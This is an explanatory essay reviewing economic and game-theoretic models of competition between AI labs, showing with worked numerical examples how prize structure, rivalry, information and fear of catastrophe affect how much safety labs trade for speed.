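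Players can also be unequal in how much they value winning. In Kräkel's model, the player who values it more works harder and is the favourite. If spread has no cap, the underdog makes its own spread infinite. This turns the contest into a lottery, which the underdog wins half the time without working, and the favourite can't prevent it. With a cap, the favourite's effort still affects who wins. In one of Kräkel's examples, a favourite who values winning more than about 2.7 times as much as its rival always chooses the smallest spread available.

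### When both players think they are better

Two equal players may each believe they are the stronger one. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) models players who overestimate their own output by a fixed amount and judge their rival's correctly. Each player knows the other is overconfident but thinks its estimate of its own output is right.

A player who feels sure of being better faces the same choice as the leader in Kräkel and Sliwka's model, except that here both players think they are the leader. If they overestimate themselves slightly, both choose the riskier project so they can put in less effort. If they overestimate themselves a lot, both choose the safer project so that they are less likely to lose through bad luck.

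In one example, the two available projects have standard deviations of 2 and 4. Rational players choose the riskier project and put in an effort of 0.75. If both players overestimate their own output by 1, they switch to the safer project and raise their effort to 1.38. Each then believes it has a 64 percent chance of winning, although the true chance is 50 percent. As the overestimate grows further, their effort falls because they feel confident enough to relax. Above about 3.3, they work less than rational players would.

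If only one player is overconfident, it works less than its rational rival and is less likely to win. It may choose a safer project than the rival, but it never chooses a riskier one.

These results concern one kind of overconfidence, the belief that one is better than one's rivals. Someone who underestimates how often an untested method fails might gamble more. Lab leaders could hold both beliefs, which would then have opposite effects on how much risk they take.

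### What carries over to AI labs

Hvide's players gamble and do little work, but "little" here means less than the same prize would produce if luck mattered less. In the example with two equal players, a prize gap four times larger brings effort back to 1 even when both have a spread of 4. Frontier labs spend heavily on research, but if they expect an enormous prize, they could still be spending less than they would on more predictable research. Their budgets alone therefore can't show whether the model fits them.

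The assumption that a wider spread costs nothing matters more. Suppose that, in the same example, the project with a spread of 4 costs extra to set up. If one player has already chosen it, the second saves only about 0.03 by doing the same, less than 1 percent of the prize gap, so any extra cost above that deters the second player. An extra cost of more than about 0.44, or 12 percent of the gap, deters both. Between those figures only one player gambles, but both work less as a result. Hvide's prediction that both gamble therefore holds only if the wider spread costs almost nothing.

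An untested training method probably costs extra, but keeping the spread of results narrow can be expensive too. Kim and colleagues observe in the 2025 version that in manufacturing, reducing errors is usually what costs money. Similarly, the testing that makes a familiar training method reliable takes researchers and chips. A lab could widen its spread cheaply by testing less, but an ambitious new method would have to be worth its cost.

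The assumption of a fixed prize also fails, since a lab with a better model can usually sell more of it even if it isn't first. As in the example with pay for each unit of output, these extra sales give labs a reason to work however much luck affects who comes first. Labs still have an incentive to gamble unless they or their investors dislike uncertain income.

There are also more than two labs, and they aren't equal. If one lab is clearly ahead, Kräkel and Sliwka's model predicts that it will play safe and its pursuer will gamble, which may make both of them spend more. With several labs close together, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the chance to gamble could raise spending rather than lower it, provided that a big success requires a big investment. That condition seems realistic for frontier models, because a lab can't try to train the world's best model without buying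 the chips.

The collusion in Hvide's model depends on each player seeing the other's spread before deciding how hard to work. This may seem the weakest of the model's assumptions, but Jacober and Santos-Pinto think the order is realistic for corporate research. In their account, firms first choose between radical and incremental projects, learn of their rivals' choices from patents, announcements or rumours, and then set their budgets. AI labs announce some of their plans but keep many of their training methods secret.

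Jacober and Santos-Pinto argue that their results, which include Hvide's as the case without overconfidence, also hold when players choose spread and effort at the same moment, but this isn't quite true of the two equal players in the first example. If the rival has a spread of 4 and an effort of 0.25, a player gains slightly by secretly switching to a spread of 1 and an effort of 0.34, because its extra effort counts for more and the rival can't respond. There is, however, an equilibrium in which each player randomly chooses between the spreads, picking the wide one about seven times in eight. Average effort is then 0.28 instead of 0.25, so secrecy makes little difference in this case.

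Safety also depends on whether gambling replaces effort or accompanies it. Two labs that behaved like Hvide's players would bet on long shots but spend less on research, which might reduce the danger that Gan attributes to faster capability research. A larger group of labs that behaved as Kim and colleagues predict would both gamble and spend more.

How bad the worst result can be also affects how much work a lab has to do to win. If the worst result of a gamble is a useless model, the lab has to invest a great deal to have a chance of a great success. But if a shortcut could cause serious damage that the lab wouldn't have to pay for, the lab can accept a small chance of a terrible result in place of some of that work.

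## When does a rational lab accept a higher chance of catastrophe?

Two rational labs may both cut safety to go faster, even when a catastrophe would destroy the prize they are competing for, although each would do better if neither cut safety.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or fast. A careful lab never causes a catastrophe, but a fast lab that wins causes one with probability p. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both get 0. If the labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast lab beats a careful one with probability q.

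Two careful labs expect 50 each. If one of them speeds up, it comes first with probability q and then avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, so it expects 100 × q(1 − p). Speeding up therefore pays when

q(1 − p) > 1/2

If a fast lab beats a careful one four times in five (q = 0.8), a lab gains by speeding up as long as the chance that doing so causes a catastrophe (p) is below 37.5 percent.

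Suppose the rival is already fast. A lab that is also fast wins half the time and expects 50 × (1 − p). If it slows down, it wins one time in five and expects 20. It does better by staying fast unless p is above 60 percent.

| Value of p | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 56 | 20 | 35 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
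| 70% | 50 | 24 | 20 | 15 |

When p is 30 percent, each lab does better by going fast whatever the other does. It expects 56 rather than 50 if the other is careful, and 35 rather than 20 if the other goes fast. So both go fast and each expects 35, although each would expect 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When p is 70 percent, each lab does better by being careful whatever the other does.

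These limits depend on how much speed improves a lab's chance of winning. If a fast lab beats a careful one only 55 percent of the time, two fast labs stay fast only while p is below 10 percent. If the fast lab wins 95 percent of the time, they stay fast until p reaches 90 percent.

These thresholds also depend on the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. If the same 100 is split into 60 for the winner and 40 for the loser, with q again at 0.8, a lab gains by speeding up against a careful rival only when p is below 12.5 percent, and by staying fast against a fast rival only when p is below about 33 percent.

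In the winner-take-all version, the labs would make the same choices if a catastrophe destroyed only the winner's prize, because the loser gets 0 either way. Whether the catastrophe is shared matters only when the loser has something to lose, such as the 40 in the split prize.

### When each lab copies the other

Between 37.5 and 60 percent, each lab does best by matching its rival, so both being careful and both being fast are equilibria. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither lab gains by being fast when its rival is careful, but each fears being the only careful one.

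When the danger is greater, a lab needs less trust in its rival to justify being careful. If p is 40 percent, a lab should be careful only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. If p is 50 percent, it needs to be only 33 percent sure. A lab that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats the two choices as equally likely, should go fast whenever p is below about 46 percent.

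Labs may therefore end up racing even when nothing forces them to. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds a similar trap in a model where the strategies that earn more tend to spread. If ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed, everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk of disaster passes 50 percent. But in the simplest version of the model, unsafe development still tends to prevail until the risk passes about 83 percent. Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which firms can respond to each other at every moment, and they also find a middle range of danger where both racing and restraint are equilibria.

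So far a catastrophe has been no worse for a lab than losing. If it also costs each lab something extra, both limits fall.

| Extra cost of a catastrophe to each lab | Speeding up against a careful rival pays if p is below | Staying fast against a fast rival pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 12% |

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes the same point from a different starting assumption, that nobody gains or loses if nobody builds a superintelligent AI. Building one while the rival pauses is then worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of catastrophe times the harm it would cause. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, building stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as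 bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above those levels a mutual pause is an equilibrium, so neither side would gain by breaking it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws the same distinction for competition between countries, arguing that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma (a stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma if states put their own survival first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This is a serious drawback in a stag hunt, because a lab that speeds up out of fear may lead a careful rival to speed up too.

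In 1942, some physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. In the two-lab game, a limit that low makes sense only if destroying the world is more than 100,000 times as bad as winning is good.

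Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the probability so precisely. In any given simulation, the atmosphere either ignited or didn't, so the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A chance of 1 percent might have been more realistic. A lab that applies its limit rationally can therefore still run far more risk than it intended.

### Teams, enmity and information

Labs can usually choose how much safety to give up. In a model that Armstrong and colleagues circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016, each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

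The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If μ is 10, a team that drops every safety precaution gets ahead by at most a tenth of the range of capability.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

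Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

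s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and there is no disaster.

More teams raise the danger because a team's own safety matters only if it wins, and each team wins less often. More enmity raises it because losing to a rival's working AI is worse for a team. A larger μ lowers it because taking fewer precautions is less likely to change who wins.

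If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. The weakest teams cut safety most because they are unlikely to win, so they have little to lose by making a win more dangerous.

If everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the strongest team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To beat it, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, which is also the probability that its AI would work. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is how much less it values a rival's success than its own. It therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses full safety if its lead is larger than e, and otherwise chooses s = Δ/e, so safety falls as the lead narrows.

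With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how close the race is raises the danger because teams can tell when cutting safety will help them win. A team without this information must choose one safety level for both close races and easy wins. Cutting safety in an easy win adds danger and gains nothing, which discourages the team from cutting it at all. A leader that knows its lead is narrow can rule out an easy win, so this possibility doesn't deter it.

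In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but the other patterns have exceptions. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 percent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67 percent risk when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

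The teams would all gain from a binding agreement to be safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates each team's expected payoff from the race before the team learns its own capability. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, that payoff would be 0.6 if all chose full safety, but only about 0.33 without an agreement when capabilities are public.

A lab with no enmity toward its rivals may still behave as if it had some, because it doubts that their AI would be safe. If it doesn't care who wins but thinks a rival's AI is only half as likely to be safe as its own, it values a rival's victory half as much as it otherwise would, just as it would with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 2, five such labs that know nothing about capabilities run a 20 percent risk of disaster. They would run no risk if each trusted the others as much as itself.

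Tan calls this extra reason to go first a saviour premium. It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the lab's estimates of its own and its rival's chances of avoiding one. If the loss would be 1,000, and a lab puts its own chance at 95 percent and its rival's at 90 percent, going first is worth an extra 50. The labs that most fear a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, although at most one of them is right.

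### Does another competitor add to the danger?

Polborn finds that two competitors can be more dangerous than three or more. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning. But if any player goes past an unknown safe limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on how careful the winner is. In Polborn's model, every player ends up using its own technology, so the risk depends on the least careful player. Any player more careful than that gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same restrictions in equilibrium, and having no restrictions is always an equilibrium. The strictest restrictions they can sustain depend only on the player that most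 wants to win.

Adding labs to the race has two opposing effects on each lab's temptation to take slightly more risk than the others. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner, so a lab gains less from the extra risk. But each lab is also less likely to win the prize, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe.

Polborn's formula implies that the effect of adding players depends on how the value of winning compares with the harm of a catastrophe. Going from two players to five reduces the temptation by about a third if the value of winning is a tenth of the harm, but increases it by 28 percent if the value is ten times the harm. Two is the most dangerous number of players whenever the value of winning is no greater than the harm. When Armstrong and colleagues set enmity to 1, extra teams usually increase the risk, which is unsurprising because a disaster is then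 no worse than losing.

Polborn's case of a small prize and a huge loss may seem more realistic for a disaster that could kill everyone. However, that model assumes restrictions cost nothing. A lab that must pay for safety out of a limited budget faces another problem when competitors enter.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

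In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed and a smaller fraction to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The reason is probably much the same as in the formula for teams that know nothing about capabilities. A firm's spending on safety protects its prize only if it wins, and each firm is less likely to win when there are more of them.

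They also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gets 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 100 whether or not it raced, and the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of firms in the race.

| Firms in the race | Chance of catastrophe | What each firm expects | What a firm expects if it alone drops out |
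|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 28% | −10 | −25 |
| 5 | 30% | −16 | −28 |

With two firms and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, each firm would have an expected payoff of 20. With three they would break even, and with four or five each would prefer that nobody raced. Yet no firm gains by leaving. If one of five firms drops out, it still faces a 28 percent risk of catastrophe from the other four and loses any chance of the prize.

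According to Dziuda, in an account by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so slowing down alone also offers little protection.

Giving each lab more resources makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives if the number of labs is below the critical size, and more likely if it is above. Whether limiting the labs' computing power reduces the risk therefore depends on how many labs there are.

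A negative expected value could also explain why some lab leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race. They may be sincere and understand the danger, since a leader who would prefer that nobody raced can still be right to think that quitting alone would make the company worse off. But the model shows only that such behaviour can be rational, and overconfidence could also produce it.

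### Does a shared loss cancel out?

Tan claims that a larger shared disaster does not deter the race. The argument compares a lab's expected payoff if it deploys a dangerous AI first with its expected payoff if its rival does. Suppose there are two labs, deployment costs I, the prize is worth V, the AI is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe does damage D to each lab. If the winner takes the whole prize, a lab's expected payoffs are as follows.

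- If it deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- If its rival deploys first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a lab compares them. The lab should deploy first whenever πV is greater than I.

For example, let the prize be 100, the cost of deploying 10, the chance of a safe result 80 percent and the loss from a catastrophe 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130, but letting the rival deploy is worth −200. The lab prefers to go first for any prize above 12.5, whereas without a rival it would deploy only for a prize above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. A larger catastrophe widens the region by raising the upper threshold, while the lower one stays the same.

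Even a lab that ignored its rival and waited for a prize above 262.5 would deploy earlier than is best for the two labs together. A catastrophe would cost them 2,000 in total, so they would jointly gain only from a prize above 512.5. The hazard externality explains this gap, which would be larger if it included harm to the public.

Tan's algebra is correct, but it compares deploying now with a rival deploying now at the same level of safety. More generally, a lab's gain from moving is

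extra expected prize, less costs − D × (chance of catastrophe if it moves − chance if it waits)

The loss from a catastrophe, D, drops out of the lab's decision only if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the lab moves. If moving makes a catastrophe more likely, a larger D deters the lab from moving. If the lab thinks moving makes a catastrophe less likely, because its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger D encourages it to move, an effect called the saviour premium.

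Now suppose the rival might not deploy if the lab waits, and both labs get 0 if neither deploys. The lab should then deploy only if it is confident enough that its rival would otherwise do so.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each lab | Deploy now | Wait, and the rival deploys | Deploy only if the chance that the rival would is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 65% |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 82.5% |
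| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 96.5% |

If its rival is certain to deploy, a lab always does better by 70 when it goes first, as Tan's argument implies. But the larger the catastrophe, the more certain the lab must be that its rival will deploy for going first to be the better choice. If it thought its rival had a 90 percent chance of deploying, it would go first if a catastrophe meant a loss of 2,000 but hold back if the loss were 10,000.

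The two-lab game gives a partial version of the same result. If the rival is careful, none of the loss cancels, because only the lab's own haste could cause a catastrophe. If the rival is fast and beats a careful lab four times in five, slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe by only a fifth, so four fifths of the loss cancels. If a fast rival always won, all of the loss would cancel, and the lab would do better to stay fast however bad the catastrophe was. Even then, two careful labs could remain careful, since neither would be facing a fast rival.

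Tan acknowledges that other assumptions lead to different conclusions, and contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the paper describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side should expect the other to speed up.

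The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a lab should believe about its rival. Tan accepts that the lab could go back to weighing the prize against the danger if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from having a deployable system. It is less clear that the rival is certain to deploy just because a race is under way. A rival that reasons the same way also has a reason to wait if it expects the lab to wait.

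Waiting can also make a catastrophe less likely if the rival deploys later. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe result rises with time spent on safety research. If the lab waits and its rival deploys some months later with a 90 percent chance of safety, the lab's expected value is −100, which is better than the −130 from deploying now.

A lab that waits may also learn from its rival's deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system early or take time to test it. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. Because the firms use similar technology, a firm that waits learns from its rival's release whether its own system is likely to be safe.

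As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little. Each hopes the other will release first and reveal whether the system is safe, although they would jointly earn more if both released early. When the danger is higher still, neither releases early, which also maximizes their joint earnings. This result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so it applies to disasters that the firms survive, and not to a catastrophe that nobody survives, where a firm would learn nothing by waiting for the other to release.

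The loss also doesn't cancel out if the losing lab's AI can still cause a catastrophe. In Tan's model, only the first AI matters. If instead both labs deploy, and each system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 36 percent, compared with 20 percent if only the rival deploys. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, deploying adds 160 to the lab's expected loss, more than twice the 70 it could gain, so it should hold back even though its rival has deployed.

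Tan concludes from the cancellation argument that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the labs' estimates of D. That follows if each lab remains certain that its rival will deploy. But a disaster that frightened both labs could also make each less sure that the other would deploy, and with a higher D, even a little doubt would make waiting the better choice.

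## How strong is the effect, and can fear of a shared disaster offset it?

A lab that slows down reduces both its chance of winning and the risk of a catastrophe. Gan quantifies both effects. A lab's hurdle is the smallest fall in hazard that would persuade it to accept a one-month delay. A lab with a high hurdle keeps going unless slowing down would make everyone much safer.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed fraction of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Because safety knowledge accumulates each month, a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the danger of the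 models it already has.

Gan compares these effects by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole takeoff period. If one more month of delay lowers that total by 0.01, the month is worth 1 percent.

### What a month's delay costs a lab

The hurdle depends on four quantities.

- N is the number of labs, which is 3 in the main scenario.
- r is the labs' impatience, the rate at which they discount later income. It is 0.25 percent a month.
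- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. It is one half, and the labs divide the other half equally.

If the industry is worth 600, for example, the prize is 300 and each of the three labs keeps 100 whether it wins or loses. The winner gets 400 and the losers get 100 each. When the labs are level, each has a one in three chance of winning and an expected payoff of 200.

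If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 300, this reduces the 200 it expects by 5, or 2.5 percent. The formula for this loss is κ(N − 1)π/N. Getting its income a month later costs the lab another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

A catastrophe would leave the lab with nothing, so lowering the total hazard by 0.01 raises its expected income by about 1 percent. But each lab creates only one third of the hazard. If a month's delay is worth V when every lab takes it, a lab that delays alone gains only V/N. It therefore accepts the delay when V/N is more than r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or, multiplying both sides by N, when

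V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, which is about 8.3 percent a month with Gan's numbers. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The hazard externality adds 0.50, because a lab that bears a third of the hazard needs three times the reduction in hazard to justify the same wait. The contest adds the remaining 7.5.

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together, so they get the full benefit of the lower hazard and none loses ground. Impatience is then the only reason not to delay, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent. Gan's common rule would maximise the labs' combined income, but it ignores harm to the public, which would presumably justify going slower still.

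### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Labs speed up until the value of a month's delay equals their hurdle. Gan calculates where they would stop speeding up with and without each of the two forces.

| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
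| Hazard externality only: speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent as much. But if the labs already count all the hazard they create, the chance is only 33 percent before the contest is removed. Removing it then lowers the chance to 6 percent, a drop of 27 points, which is only 39 percent of the common rule's 69-point reduction.

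The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest makes a month's delay cost a lab 2.5 percent of its expected income. This becomes 7.5 percent in the hurdle only because the lab counts just a third of the hazard. So it would be misleading to give either 91 percent or 39 percent as the contest's share of the extra danger. Gan also reports the average of the two, 65 percent, but there is no particular reason to treat that as the true share.

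Changing the prize gap while keeping the total fixed better tests whether a flatter reward would make labs safer. If the winner got 300 and the losers 150 each, instead of 400 and 100, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If the winner got 500 and the losers 50 each, it would rise to 81 percent. A larger gap could not raise it further, because the labs would already be putting 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and the rest into safety.

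These results assume a very dangerous technology. Gan repeats the exercise for a scenario in which racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The hurdle is then about 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap between those two probabilities if it is removed before the hazard externality, and 20 percent if it is removed after. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality matters slightly more than the contest in this scenario.

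### How far to trust these numbers

Gan took the main inputs (the three companies, the 18 months and the 75 percent) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Those inputs are the group's judgments about a hypothetical future, and none of the figures above is a measurement.

The size of the contest term needs even more caution, because Gan had no data on how much a head start helps a lab. Gan instead worked backwards from the assumption that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research. At that pace, a month's delay is worth 8.25 percent. Impatience and the hazard externality account for 0.75 of the 8.25, and Gan chose κ so that the contest would account for the rest.

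The contest term therefore includes any other reason for labs to hurry. A lab might race because it thinks its own AI would be safer than a rival's, or because its leaders underestimate the danger. The formula would include both in the effect of the prize.

Gan also assumes that labs discount the future by 3 percent a year, which seems low for companies whose investors expect high returns. At 20 percent a year, impatience and the hazard externality would account for 5 of the hurdle's 8.25 points. The contest would account for the other 3.25, or 39 percent instead of 91 percent.

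The two scenarios also differ in how much a year's lead must improve a lab's odds of winning to explain why it races. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the lead has to multiply those odds by 2.5. With a 25 percent chance, multiplying them by about 1.12 is enough. Evidence on how long commercial leads last in AI could help to show which scenario is closer to the truth.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality alone would make the labs race at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a takeoff as fast as Gan's, so the figure for Gan's scenario is probably higher, but it could still be below 12 percent.

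Delay helps in the main scenario because a year of safety research is assumed to cut the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only prolong the exposure to existing models, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Anyone who thinks researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by building it should therefore expect much less from a slowdown than Gan does.

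The 69-month takeoff is also hard to take literally. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the labs do, so by the end they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. It isn't clear who would pay for this while the labs barely improved their models. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would be at least 47 percent.

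### How much fear would it take?

In Gan's model, a catastrophe costs a lab only its future income. This may be accurate for a company that cares just about its shareholders' money, but the people who run the company could also die.

Suppose that a catastrophe costs the lab an extra m times the income it expects. Each reduction in hazard is then worth 1 + m times as much to it as before, while a month's delay costs the same. The hurdle becomes

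[Nr + κ(N − 1)π] / (1 + m)

If m is 2, the hurdle falls from 8.25 to 2.75 percent, the same as if each lab counted all the hazard it creates. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 75 to 33 percent. If m is 10, the hurdle is 0.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, as it would be with no contest. Fear can therefore offset the whole effect of the prize if labs see a catastrophe as about eleven times as bad as losing all their expected income.

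Fear of a shared disaster restrains a lab here because its own speed adds to the danger whatever its rivals do. In Tan's argument, by contrast, a rival's deployment is just as dangerous as the lab's own, so the loss from a catastrophe cancels out when the lab compares the two.

It is hard to say whether real labs are this afraid. Someone who values their own life far above the company's profits would have an m well above 10. But they would also need to believe that the danger is real and that a month's delay reduces it. A lab that underestimates the chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten also undervalues delay by a factor of ten, which would cancel most of the effect of an m of 10.

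### When firms can respond to each other

Labs in Gan's model set their speed once, so they can't react to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can react to each other, which makes voluntary restraint possible.

The model has a safety threshold, the highest capability level that is currently safe. The threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers and institutions learn more, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further above it.

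Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, where two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold rises. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader goes as far ahead as it finds worthwhile and then waits.

An example with invented numbers shows how danger affects the choice. Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, while the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit gained in a year adds 40 percentage points to the firm's own annual profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20 percent a year (40 − 20). If both pace, gaining half a unit each, it grows by 10 percent (20 − 10). Each firm's profit therefore grows 10 points faster when both race, but racing exposes them to the hazard.

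If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, both firms are better off racing than pacing, so pacing can't last. A firm that stops pacing and races from then on will earn at least as much as if both had raced, because it earns more when its rival stays behind.

Suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival never slows down. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, its profit grows by 20 points less each year (half of 40), but there is no danger for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is above 20 percent a year, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival is still racing, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

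In general, the two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of the threshold, α is the effect of a unit of capability on a firm's own profit, and β is its effect on the rival's profit. The table gives the value of each firm in the example, as a multiple of its current annual profit, if the firms discount the future by 25 percent a year.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
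|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 15% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 15 percent, both firms would prefer to pace, but they may still race. A leader that slowed down alone would give up 20 points of growth to avoid a hazard of 15, and its rival would soon catch up and carry on. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to.

Rivalry creates this trap. Suppose a firm's progress no longer took anything from its rival and raised its own profit by only 20 percent per unit. Joint growth would be the same as before, but both limits would be 10 percent. Firms would race below 10 percent, where both prefer racing, and pace above it. Competition does its harm between 10 and 20 percent, where it can keep the firms racing against their own interests.

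When the hazard is high, a firm can slow the race by dropping back and letting its rival lead. Since a disaster would end the rival's profits too, the rival now has its own reason to slow down.

Faster progress on safety also encourages restraint. If the threshold rises by 0.9 units a year instead of 0.5, the limits fall from 10 and 20 percent to 2 and 4 percent. The firms then give up very little growth by pacing, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make it worthwhile.

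These results apply to firms that start at or near the threshold. Firms already far above it face a worse choice, because their existing models remain dangerous during a pause. In the example with a 25 percent hazard, two level firms would rather race forever than pause for more than about two and a half years, which is how far above the threshold they would be after racing for that long. A late warning may therefore fail to stop a race that the same warning would have prevented if it had come earlier.

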